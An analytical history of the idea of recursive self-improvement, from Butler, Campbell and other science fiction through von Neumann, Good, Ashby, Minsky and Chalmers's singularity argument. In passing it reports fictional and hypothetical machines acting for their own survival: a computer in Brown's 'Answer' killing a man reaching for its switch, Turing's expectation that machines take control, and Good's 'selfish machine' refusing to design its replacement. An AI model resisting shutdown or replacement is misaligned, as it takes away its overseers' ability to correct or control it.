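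Fredric Brown reduced the same idea to a single page in "Answer" (1954), which the neuroscientist Christof Koch retells in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Engineers solder the last connection between all the giant computers on ninety-six billion planets, combining the knowledge of all the galaxies in one circuit. Somebody then asks it whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God", it replies, and when a man leaps for the switch, lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. Brown assumes that combining enough knowledge produces new powers and a will to survive as well as new answers, but the story is too short to explain why.

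Other writers described machines that produce new kinds of machine but don't absorb all knowledge. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), Western forces in a long war release robots that repair and manufacture themselves. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach, and they start to produce new types, each harder to tell from a human being. Taylor and Dorin consider this the most explicit treatment of machine reproduction and evolution in early science fiction. In "Crabs on the Island" (1958), by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, an inventor releases small self-copying robots on an island to compete for metal, expecting the competition to breed better weapons. It does, and a large crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth. Dneprov's story is closer to Marshall's paper than to Dick's story, because no crab plans the next one.

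In Joseph E. Kelleam's less famous story "Rust" (1939), robots that have outlived humanity try to design and build more of their kind before they corrode, but fail. Nearly everyone else who wrote about machines as designers assumed the machines would succeed.

### The works compared

| Work | Does it gather all knowledge? | Does it design its successor? |
|---|---|---|
| Swift, *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) | It has all the words but no facts | No |
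| Butler, "Darwin among the Machines" (1863) and *Erewhon* (1872) | No | No; people improve the machines |
| Marshall, "Ye Machine" (c. 1867) | No; it learns from its own experience | No; its copies vary by accident |
| Eliot, "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879) | No | No; natural selection improves the machines |
| Beresford, *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) | Nearly, but the mind is a child's | No |
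| Williams, "The Mind Machine" (1919) | No | Unclear; at most it designs weapons |
| Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1920) | No | No; the robots need a human formula |
| Wright, "Automata" (1929) | No | Yes |
| Britton, *Brain* (1930) | Nearly; it directs research | No |
| Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Yes | Yes |
| Campbell, "The Machine" (1935) | Not as part of its task | Yes, on its makers' orders |
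| Kelleam, "Rust" (1939) | No | The robots try and fail |
| Leinster, "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) | Yes, through the central stores | No |
| Dick, "Second Variety" (1953) | No | Yes |
| Brown, "Answer" (1954) | Yes | No |

### How original was Campbell?

Most parts of the idea were already in print. Butler had compared how fast machines and living things develop, and had described improvements that accumulate without limit. Wright had written about machines that design their offspring, and Britton about a central mind that directs research. Of the works in the table, only "The Last Evolution" clearly includes both, and Campbell also makes one depend on the other. He also seems to have been the first to describe each machine in the chain, with its name and abilities, whereas Wright skips centuries between episodes.

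An earlier story with both halves of the idea may well exist. Taylor and Dorin warn that they looked mainly at works in English, and pulp magazines of the period printed many stories that few people have read since.

Campbell usually gets less credit than this. *AI Risk & Opportunity* mentions his story only as a cross-reference under Butler's letter, in an entry about machines that replace people. Muehlhauser credits the intelligence explosion to Good's 1959 lecture and treats work by the mathematician John von Neumann in the late 1940s as a forerunner. His subject is catastrophic risk, which may explain the choice, but Campbell's story fits poorly under Butler's letter. In the letter people build the machines that displace them, while Campbell's machines build one another and try to keep people alive. One reader of Muehlhauser's timeline suggested that von Neumann, in 1948, may have been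 the first to talk explicitly about machines that create machines more intelligent than themselves, but Campbell had done so in fiction in 1932.

He may or may not have taken any of it from his predecessors. Alignment Forum's *History of AI Risk Thought* says that science fiction writers picked up Butler's idea, and names Čapek and Campbell as the most notable. There is real evidence that some other writers were influenced by earlier ones. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work, which includes "The Machine Stops" (1909), where people who live underground depend on a machine for everything and die when its repair system breaks down. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Odd John* (1935) refers to Beresford's character Victor Stott as though he had been a real person, so Stapledon certainly knew of Beresford's book.

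The case for Campbell's debt to Butler rests on resemblance. "The Machine" is very like "The Machine Stops" and parts of *Erewhon* in its picture of people ruined by comfort. Taylor and Dorin point out the likeness without claiming that Campbell had read either. He could have, but he could equally have started where Butler did, with Darwin and a world full of machinery that improved every year.

Marshall's paper shows that a resemblance between two works is weak evidence of influence. It describes machines that reproduce, vary and compete, as Dneprov's crabs do, but it was not published until 1994, so no pulp fiction writer can have borrowed from it. Butler believed that Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*, but Taylor and Dorin think the truth was more complicated. When someone in Eliot's dialogue asks the narrator where he got such ideas, he answers that they "seem to be flying around in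 the air with other germs".

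## How did the idea reach mathematicians, and did it come from fiction?

Between 1948 and 1966, a few mathematicians and scientists seriously considered whether a machine could make something better than itself. Campbell could simply write in his story that F-2 outdid F-1, but they had to deal with an objection that sounds like common sense, that makers can't put more into a product than they have. If that is right, then in a chain of machines that design machines, each should be worse than the one before.

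### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on some of the first electronic computers, thought the objection was right about simple machines. A machine that stamps out spoons has to contain the shape of a spoon in some form, plus a press and a motor, so it is more complicated than the spoon. In a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *John von Neumann*, he says machines therefore give the impression that "complication, or productive potentiality in an organization, is degenerative". On this view, each generation would be simpler than the one before, and the series would soon end.

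But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones. Von Neumann wanted to know what a machine would need to do the same. His colleague Arthur Burks completed von Neumann's unfinished work on the question and published it as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

1. Take a machine, A, that can read a description of any machine from a tape and build that machine out of loose parts.
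2. Add a second machine, B, that copies any tape without interpreting it.
3. Add a controller, C. It makes A build whatever the tape describes, makes B copy the tape, and puts the copy inside the new machine.
4. Give A, B and C together a tape that describes A, B and C. They will build a complete copy of themselves, with its own tape, which can do the same again.
5. Now add the description of some extra device, D, to the tape. The offspring will have A, B, C and D, so it is more complicated than the machinery that built it.

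The machine first follows the tape as instructions and then copies it. Otherwise, it would need a description of itself that included the description, which would have to include another description, and so on without end.

Machines below some threshold of complexity can only build simpler ones, while those above it can build machines at least as complicated as themselves. Crystals copy their own structure without ever becoming more complex, so copying alone isn't the achievement. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, a later mathematical treatment, assigns each entity a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases rank falls irreversibly from parent to descendant. Only entities that start at or above a certain rank can avoid this.

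Von Neumann knew how limited the machines of his time were. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he estimated that the human nervous system had about ten billion neurons and that man-made automata had between a thousand and a million parts. Even the largest machines therefore had only one part for every ten thousand neurons in a person.

His argument removes one reason to think Campbell's chain is impossible, but it is about complexity rather than intelligence. A bacterium, for example, is above the threshold but designs nothing. Step 5 also leaves open how the description of D gets onto the tape. An engineer could write it there, or an accidental change to the tape could add something useful that later generations inherit, as in Marshall's "Ye Machine".

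The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch suggested another source in 1952. He called von Neumann's proposal "most fascinating" and explained how such a machine could pick up parts from its surroundings, assemble another like itself and set it loose. He added that the machine could learn, so it could make others "better adapted to its environment". In McCulloch's version, the improvement comes from something the machine has learned, as it does when F-1 builds F-2. But he doesn't suggest that the better-adapted machine would also be better at making the next one, and Good's argument depends on that.

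Some writers give von Neumann more credit for the idea because he once spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs. Vinge suggests in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

### Turing's lecture and Good's review

The mathematician Alan Turing made the case for thinking machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk he gave on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He supposed that such machines were possible and asked what would happen if people built them. He expected them to overtake human intelligence before long, because they wouldn't die and could talk to one another to "sharpen their wits". He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

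Turing's machines therefore improve after people have built them, unlike Butler's. But they improve the way a group of scholars might, by living long and arguing with each other. Turing doesn't describe them designing better machines, so the process could be quite slow.

Good came closer to the later argument in one sentence of his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951). He wrote that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior "if the machine could do its own programming". He may have chosen programming because a computer's behaviour depends largely on its program. A machine that writes its own programs can change how it works without needing new parts.

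Like von Neumann's threshold, this one separates two kinds of machine, but by whether they have a particular skill. Good later treated the sentence as his first statement of the intelligence explosion and cited the review for it in 1962 and 1965. That reading is a little generous, because he wrote that the machine would surpass people but didn't add that it would go on to surpass itself.

### Ashby's selector

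The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took on the common-sense objection in his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, explains that the question was about more than chess. A famous argument for the existence of God assumes that nothing can show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby replied that a machine can show more design than its designer put in if it learns from experience, because its surroundings supply the rest, and the true designer is then the person and the environment together.

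The same chapter reprints Ashby's 1956 paper, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", which describes how a machine might do this. Ashby first claims that solving a problem always means selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, as when a chess player picks one legal move or a child taking an intelligence test picks one word.

He argues that producing the possibilities is easy because any random process will do it if it runs long enough. He takes an equation of thirteen symbols and assumes fifty possible characters for each, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. Treating each molecule's left and right turns as binary digits, he calculates that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce false equations just as readily, and a mathematician's only advantage over the air is the ability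 to reject those.

A machine could therefore be more intelligent than its designer, in Ashby's sense, if it did more selecting than the designer did. He measures selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose he decides which of two plumbers to call, a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. His small choice has led to a much larger one that selects the same plumber.

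To make this automatic, Ashby joins two systems. The first, X, is the system with the problem, such as an economy. The second, S, is a selector that feeds random changes into X until X meets a condition set by the designer. The combined system can therefore settle only in a state that solves the problem, and the designer need not know that state in advance. Ashby had built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat, which had to keep four needles steady at the centre. If a bystander upset its settings, it tried others from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until the needles were stable again.

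The drawback is the time this takes. Ashby gives the example of a chessboard with ten men on each side and six possible squares for each man. He estimates that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need almost a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both players. His figure is far too high for chess, because he lets all ten men on a side move at once. A real player moves one man at a time, which gives about sixty choices per turn and about 13 million possibilities over the four turns. The same machine could check those in thirteen seconds. But his general point is sound, because the number of combinations grows very quickly when many things can vary together.

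Most of the paper's second half is about avoiding this. A problem with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each has 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations, but if the machine can settle each part separately, it has only 100,000 options to try, which takes just over a day at one a second. It can also search in a model instead of the real thing, as the astronomers Leverrier and Adams did when they located Neptune with pencil and paper.

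Existing knowledge also shortens the search. In a small example of Ashby's, a searcher who knows roughly how the solutions are spread out needs about 2.4 trials on average instead of 3.6. This searcher uses knowledge to rule out places where the answer is unlikely to be, whereas Campbell's machine in "The Last Evolution" combines facts into new ideas.

His reasoning assumes that someone states the goal in a form the selector, S, can check, and that S gets reliable information about whether X meets it. In the economic example, the goal is fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. S would accept any society that met these conditions, however unpleasant it was in other ways. The reasoning also assumes that the random changes include a solution and that S reaches it in a reasonable time.

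Suppose the problem is to design a more intelligent machine. The selector then needs a test for greater intelligence, so somebody must know how to recognise a better machine, even if nobody knows how to build one. Chess ability is easy to test, because the two machines can play each other. Scientific ability in general is much harder to test, since a proposed theory may take years to check.

The selector also stays the same throughout. Ashby compares his amplifier to the engines that give a workman ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and remarks that the same ratio for the mind would mean an IQ of a million. But like those engines, his selector doesn't build a better version of itself. His argument explains how a designer can get out more than he put in, but doesn't by itself explain how this could happen repeatedly in a chain.

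### Good's explosion

Good gave his IBM lecture in December 1958, and the company printed it in June 1959. Most of it is about networks of artificial neurons. He cites an earlier book of Ashby's for the idea that such a network can begin in a largely random state. In its favour he argues, as Ashby would have recognised, that a large enough random network already contains every smaller network its builders will ever need.

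Good also saw that improvement is hard to recognise. A machine that could tell when it had found a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and so get better without a teacher. Statisticians could already measure how well a method separates clusters in simple data, but they had no such measure for most other things. He suggested giving the machine a preference for simple hypotheses, which was a partial answer at best, since a simple hypothesis can easily be false.

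Near the end of the lecture, he argued that once engineers had a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, they could set it to designing a better one, and then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Unlike Ashby's amplifier, this machine produces another machine that can design. After that, Good expected to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and people would no longer need to work.

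Good added that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". The phrase suggests nuclear physics, in which a lump of uranium can sustain a chain reaction only above a certain size. If machines were like this, the world would pass quickly from having no very good ones to having a great many. Good valued work on intelligent programs for ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt. He didn't calculate the critical size or explain why usefulness should arrive so suddenly.

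*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes how engineers might reach that point. They would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant faster than any science had before.

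Good thought the lizard was probably the hardest part, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and only about a million of those years involved human forms. If difficulty is proportional to time, the human stage should be a small part of the work. But evolution's timetable may not show how hard each stage would be for an engineer, and in the IBM lecture Good had called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind".

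Good was also less confident in the 1962 text than in the earlier one. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it more likely than not that there was none. If there was one, machines would be "fantastically useful" for finding information but uninspired, and the best hope of an explosion would be to breed people of greater genius.

### The machine of 1965

Good's famous paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished a first draft in April 1963. The paper defines the ultraintelligent machine and also responds to the engineer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because making people in the usual way is easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, though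 he gave no calculation for that figure.

The explosion takes up only a few sentences. Most of the paper is about memory, meaning and how to build the machine. In the machine's artificial neural network, huge numbers of units would work at the same time, as neurons do in the brain. Wiring so many units together would be difficult, so he proposed giving each one a tiny short-range radio. Two units would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and the connection would be stronger the more closely they were tuned. Teachers would train the machine much as people teach a child, partly through ordinary language. When it did well, they would reward it, and the connections it had used would become stronger.

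An ordinary computer would handle the tasks that engineers could reduce to exact rules. The machine would also have a large library, a "multimillion dollar information-retrieval installation" in Good's words, with great capacity but fairly low speed. This library is the nearest thing in his design to F-1's memory, but it is an accessory. He included it partly because it would add little to the cost, since simulating all the neurons in a brain at ten dollars each might take a hundred billion dollars.

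Good's reason for giving storage such a small part is that machines were already good at it. A person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, he estimated, and a computer of the early 1960s could hold that many without much difficulty. People are remarkable for recall, which is the ability to bring up the one relevant fact at the right moment. Good treated recall as a problem in probability. If D is a stored memory and W<sub>1</sub>, W<sub>2</sub> and so on are clues, then

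log P(D, given the clues) = log P(D) + I(D : W<sub>1</sub>) + I(D : W<sub>2</sub>) + … + interactions.

Here P(D) is the probability that D is the right memory before any clues, and I(D : W) is the information that a clue gives about it. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. Suppose a memory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the first clue makes it ten times as likely, and the second makes it another twenty times as likely. If the clues are independent, its chance is now 1 in 5. The interactions correct for clues that overlap, such as "has grey hair" and "is old".

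The hard part is handling the interactions among many clues at once. Good believed that the brain does this with overlapping groups of neurons, so that two memories with something in common share some neurons. He guessed that only a machine with millions of units working together could compete with the brain.

He also wanted the machine to store meanings rather than wordings. If each proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, storing only its meaning reduces the storage needed by a factor of a hundred. For associations between pairs of propositions, the reduction is a factor of ten thousand, because each pair could otherwise appear in a hundred times a hundred versions.

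Good had a theory of how a machine could retrieve its stored knowledge, which Campbell's story lacks. But Good concedes that the greatest mental achievements need more than memory, so a machine with perfect recall might still be a poor inventor. Until the machine existed, he expected the best work to come from people and computers working closely together, with computers supplying speed and accuracy and people supplying imagination. Campbell's narrator divides the work similarly, though he describes the machines as slow. Good thought the division would be temporary, at least in chess, where much of what looks like imagination to an amateur is routine to a master.

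### Minsky's self-model

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, made a similar prediction in a 1966 article. He expected machines to evolve quickly once their programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". Each machine would have a model of how it worked, and would correct the model and upgrade its own workings. He thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop.

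Minsky adds the machine's model of itself. A machine that changes itself at random needs a selector like Ashby's to weed out the failures, but one that understands how it works can predict which changes will help and try those first. Good's machine of 1962 learns about its own construction from its teachers, whereas Minsky's keeps its own model of itself and corrects it. As the model improves, the machine should get better at choosing changes, so each improvement might make the next one easier. But by using the word "genuine", Minsky assumes that somebody has already found the kind of program that can do all this.

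### Did any of it come from fiction?

Turing certainly drew on fiction. He names *Erewhon* in his lecture, so he knew Butler's machines and expected his listeners to know them too. He takes from the novel the prospect that machines will take control. He can't have found machines that design their successors there, because in *Erewhon* people improve the machines. Von Neumann started instead from the question of how living things avoid the decline he saw in machines. Ashby's 1956 paper likewise draws its comparisons from engines and Darwinian selection, not fiction.

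Just after introducing the intelligence explosion in 1965, Good called it curious that "this point" is so seldom made outside science fiction, and said that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He could have meant the explosion or the need to keep the machine under control, which he had just mentioned, but either way he knew of stories that made the point.

Good mentions one of them, in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. He gives no title, author or date, and one sentence of plot is too little to identify the story. None of the works in the earlier table has this plot. Stories about computers with a sense of self were common enough. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* describes one called "Problem for Emmy", in which a computer starts typing "Who am I?", but that isn't a refusal to design anything.

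The story almost certainly isn't one of Campbell's two best-known treatments of the subject, because the machines in those don't worry about being replaced. In "The Last Evolution", F-1 burns itself out to start F-2, and in "The Machine" the Machine improves itself because its makers told it to.

The story also doesn't seem to have given Good the idea of an explosion, which he had already described at IBM. He even made the point about refusal in his 1962 text without mentioning fiction. He wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In 1965 he gave much the same solution, this time mentioning the story. He may have come across the story in between, or he may have already known it in 1962 and left it out.

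Good's 1965 reference list has more than a hundred entries, none of them fiction and none by Campbell. For the intelligence explosion, he cites only his own 1951 review, IBM lecture and 1962 text. But the list is weak evidence of what he had read, because it omits the science fiction story he describes in the paper. It also omits Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war and whose 1950 paper he had cited three years earlier.

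No link between Campbell and Good is documented, though one is possible. Good was fifteen when "The Last Evolution" appeared, and he evidently read science fiction at some point. The 1961 reprint came too late to have given him the idea, since he had lectured on it in 1958. Similarities between their work don't settle the matter. Good's suggestion of breeding people for genius if machines reach a limit resembles the plot of Campbell's "Rebellion", but he cites a 1961 article by R. A. McConnell for it.

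Even among the scientists, it is hard to trace how the idea passed from one to the next. The IBM lecture cites von Neumann for his work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts, not for the threshold. That work appeared in *Automata Studies*, a collection that also contains Ashby's paper on the intelligence amplifier, according to the bibliography in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Good had therefore probably seen Ashby's paper, though he cites only Ashby's book.

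Mathematicians' influence on fiction is much easier to document than the reverse. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* records that Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about computers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the film with Kubrick, quoted Good and Minsky in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (December 1968) and predicted a "mental explosion" within a few generations of computers, each of which would perhaps last only a few months.

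## Which steps of the later argument are in the story, and are they specified well enough?

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers starts from Good's ultraintelligent machine. He notes in a footnote that science fiction had already imagined a chain of ever more intelligent machines, perhaps most notably in Campbell's "The Last Evolution", but he doesn't examine the story further. He writes out Good's reasoning as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. We can also use his list to check how much of the argument Campbell had in 1932.

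### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses three labels. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and "AI+" means artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
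3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

The conclusion is that AI++ will come before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. This timeline is more cautious than that of Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

Chalmers supports each premise separately. He expects AI because the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to imitate, and because evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Computer programs can nearly always be improved, but some other methods can't be extended this way. Having children, for example, reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody produces geniuses by getting better at it. For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers uses Good's argument that a better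 designer designs a better machine.

All three premises and the conclusion hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, as when governments ban the research or a machine prefers not to create a successor. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacle.

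This proviso doesn't protect the argument from every refutation, though it can seem to. In the paper, a defeater can only block the use of an ability, so if AI+ systems turn out to be unable to design anything better than themselves, the argument is wrong. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry. If machines run short of computing power, one could say that circumstances stopped them, or that they never had the ability, in which case the argument has failed. After hearing Chalmers give the argument as a talk, a writer for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, complained that the premises held only if nothing got in the way, and that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, though the paper does define them.

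### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose people can build a machine at most 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, this machine can design one 10 per cent better than anything people could design. That second machine is 21 per cent more intelligent than people, the third is 33 per cent more intelligent, and the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent.

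The thesis only needs to hold for one type of machine, over as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes a later version in which Chalmers restricts the thesis to a certain class of systems.

It could still be false. Intelligence may have an upper limit, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. The gains may shrink from one generation to the next, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. J. S. Hall makes the related point that a machine as intelligent as a human could presumably build another of the same level, but this doesn't imply that either the machine or its makers can improve themselves without limit.

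Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is fairly thin. He observes that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small in absolute terms, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This suggests that small differences can have large effects on what people design. It doesn't show that a designer of minds can keep making better designers, since Turing's computer designed nothing. Replying to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

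### The premises in the story

| Part of the argument | What Campbell does with it |
|---|---|
| There will be AI | Assumes it; people built thinking machines before the story opens |
| AI soon leads to AI+ | Assumes it; Roal already calls the machines "far more intelligent" than people |
| AI+ soon leads to AI++ | Shows it; the science-machines build F-1, F-1 builds F-2, and F-2 builds the globes |
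| No defeater stops the machines | Shows it; the invasion gives them a reason to act, and the green beam doesn't hurt them |
| More intelligence brings proportionately more skill at design | Leaves it out |
| Intelligence can be measured | Leaves it out |

Campbell gives the thinking machines a short history, in which people invented an artificial ear, then an eye and, much later, a brain, but he doesn't explain how they did it. He gives Roal an argument about where machines come from, which contrasts oddly with Chalmers's. Chalmers reasons that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, designers can too. Roal thinks chance could produce living things but never a machine able to copy itself, so life had to come first and build the machine.

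The notion of a defeater helps explain why the machines didn't build F-1 decades earlier, when they already could have. In Chalmers's terms, they had the capacity but lacked the motivation until the Outsiders came. Chalmers would also expect a disaster like the invasion, which kills all but two people on Earth, to stop the process, but in the story it continues because by 2538 the designers are machines.

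Campbell's chain has only three designs between the science-machines and the golden globe, so if the globe were a hundred times as intelligent as the science-machines, each design would have to multiply intelligence by about 4.6 on average. Nothing in the story rules this out, but Campbell gives less explanation for these steps, even though steps of that size need more explanation than steps of 10 per cent.

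Command of energy is the ability whose growth Campbell explains, since F-2's new source of power lets it make the globes. But his chain can end in a superior mind only if intelligence rises along with power, and he gives little reason why it should.

### Seed AI

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives one possible reason why the next step should succeed. It compares the human mind with a seed AI, which is built to understand and improve its own design. People can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons, so they can't rewire their brains even if they know what they would like to change. Evolution wired the brain but can't plan, so it rarely finds two changes that are harmful separately and useful together, whereas engineers make coordinated changes all the time. A mind that could read its own design, and perhaps perceive computer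 code as directly as people perceive shapes, should find improvements that neither evolution nor a surgeon could.

In Yudkowsky's account, a weak AI is bad at understanding any complicated system, including itself, so at first it could improve only small parts of its own design, using clear tests of success that its programmers supply. The large gains come only after it has considerable general intelligence, and most of his paper is about how to build that. LessWrong's *Seed AI* gives a bolder definition, in which the program rewrites its own code without human intervention and may begin with minimal intelligence. Chalmers also allows that the chain could start below the human level, but he doesn't think it's obvious that anything less intelligent than people can start it.

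The golden globe's remark that F-2 has "planted the seed" resembles the term "seed AI" mostly by coincidence. The globe improves itself by doubling in size, but Campbell never suggests that it studies its own design to do so. It also overpowers a fleet soon after it appears, whereas a seed AI starts out weak. F-1 is a little closer to a seed AI. It holds the knowledge of the machines that built it, so it presumably knows how it works, and it uses a new kind of memory in its successor.

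By 2017, Yudkowsky had come to see self-improvement as one part of the wider question of how a system's power grows as it gets more resources and better design. He explains this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and became far better than any human, without being anything like a seed AI.

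### Is intelligence one quantity?

Calling one machine 10 per cent more intelligent than another requires a measure of intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires any singularity hypothesis to specify what quantity is supposed to grow, how its growth accelerates, and why that leads to a break in history. Many psychologists believe that a single factor, general intelligence, underlies people's performance on very different mental tests, but others regard this factor as a statistical artefact. Even if it is real, abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

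Campbell's characters disagree about whether humans or machines are more intelligent. Roal says the machines are, while F-2 tells Roal that human brains have leapt ahead. Both could be right, because Roal is thinking of logic and adaptability and F-2 of imagination. If imagination counts for enough, the machines of 2538 are not AI+. F-2 also says that C-R-U-1 is "not a scientist" but a ruler. C-R-U-1 is better than F-2 at noticing what remains to be done but apparently worse at research, and the story gives no way to weigh these abilities against each other.

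Choosing a single measure doesn't remove the difficulty, because whether growth is proportionate depends on the scale. Suppose four machines in a chain score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test, so that each is 100 per cent better than its maker. If we count doublings instead, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the improvements from one to the next are 100, 50 and 33 per cent, which seem to be shrinking. Chalmers admits this, and asks only for a measure that fits our ordinary sense of what far greater intelligence would be. That is reasonable, but people have little ordinary sense of how much more intelligent one superhuman machine is than another.

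### A chess machine that can't design

A machine can also be brilliant at a task without being good at designing machines for it. Imagine a program that plays chess at a rating of 1,400, the level of a modest club player, and can write chess programs. The best one it can write plays at 1,500, so it can design a better player than itself and might start a chain of improvement. It then practises against itself until its rating doubles to 2,800, roughly the level of a world champion, but it learns nothing about programming. The best program it can write still plays at 1,500, so it can no longer design a better player than itself.

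Chalmers's notation shows exactly what has gone wrong. Let G(x) be the chess rating of machine x, and G′(x) the highest rating of any machine that x can create. If a is the program after its practice and b is the same program before, proportionality requires that

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

The right-hand side is 2,800 / 1,400, or 2. The left-hand side is 1,500 / 1,500, or 1. The proportionality thesis is therefore false for this machine, so the step from AI+ to AI++ fails too. The example doesn't affect Chalmers's first two premises. If intelligence were only skill at chess, people would have built AI and then AI+, and the process would have stopped there.

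"Doubled" means less here than it seems to. Chess ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, but the same improvement would then be only 58 per cent. The thesis fails on either scale, because the machine has improved at chess but not at design.

Real game-playing programs resemble this one. Yudkowsky's example in 2002 was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov using a method that did not carry over to anything outside chess. He imagined a mind's abilities as a landscape with hills and spikes, where a spike at chess raises nothing else but a spike at learning or self-improvement tends to raise everything around it.

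Chalmers gives a similar reply to the objection. He says the argument needs two capacities, and neither has to be intelligence, let alone skill at chess. The first, G, is self-amplifying, which means that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that every increase in G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with still more G. The second, H, is a capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science, that rises when G rises far enough. If both exist, G will explode and H will follow, unless there are defeaters.

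His candidate for G is the ability to program. People could plausibly build a better programmer than any human, and that machine could plausibly write a better programmer still. The chess machine would then be a by-product, since a superb programmer might be hopeless at chess but could still write a program that plays well. Chalmers similarly allows that a great designer need not be happy but may be able to create happy systems.

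The argument can now be made without the word "intelligence", which answers the complaint that the word is too vague. But someone still has to find a capacity that is self-amplifying, and calling programming a "not unreasonable" candidate falls well short of showing that it qualifies. Writing a program that sorts lists may take quite different skills from writing a program that invents better ways to write programs. Chalmers accepts that there is a real question about how well such abilities correlate. His argument is therefore well specified as a conditional, but its most important condition remains unproved.

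### Who is the self?

People in this debate use "self" for things of very different sizes. LessWrong's definition of seed AI is about one program. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) also covers only software, and surveys several types that improve themselves. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson describes an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another, so the thing that improves is a firm. Yudkowsky writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. He also describes a view, roughly Hanson's, in which no single AI ever contributes more than a tiny part of progress in computer science. On that view, the world economy improves itself, with each AI as one worker in it.

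Whether the thing improving itself is an economy or a single program affects what counts as evidence. Economies have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years, so there is a long record of how fast that process goes, but there is no such record for a program that can redesign itself in an afternoon. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, if one is thinking of an economy and the other of a program.

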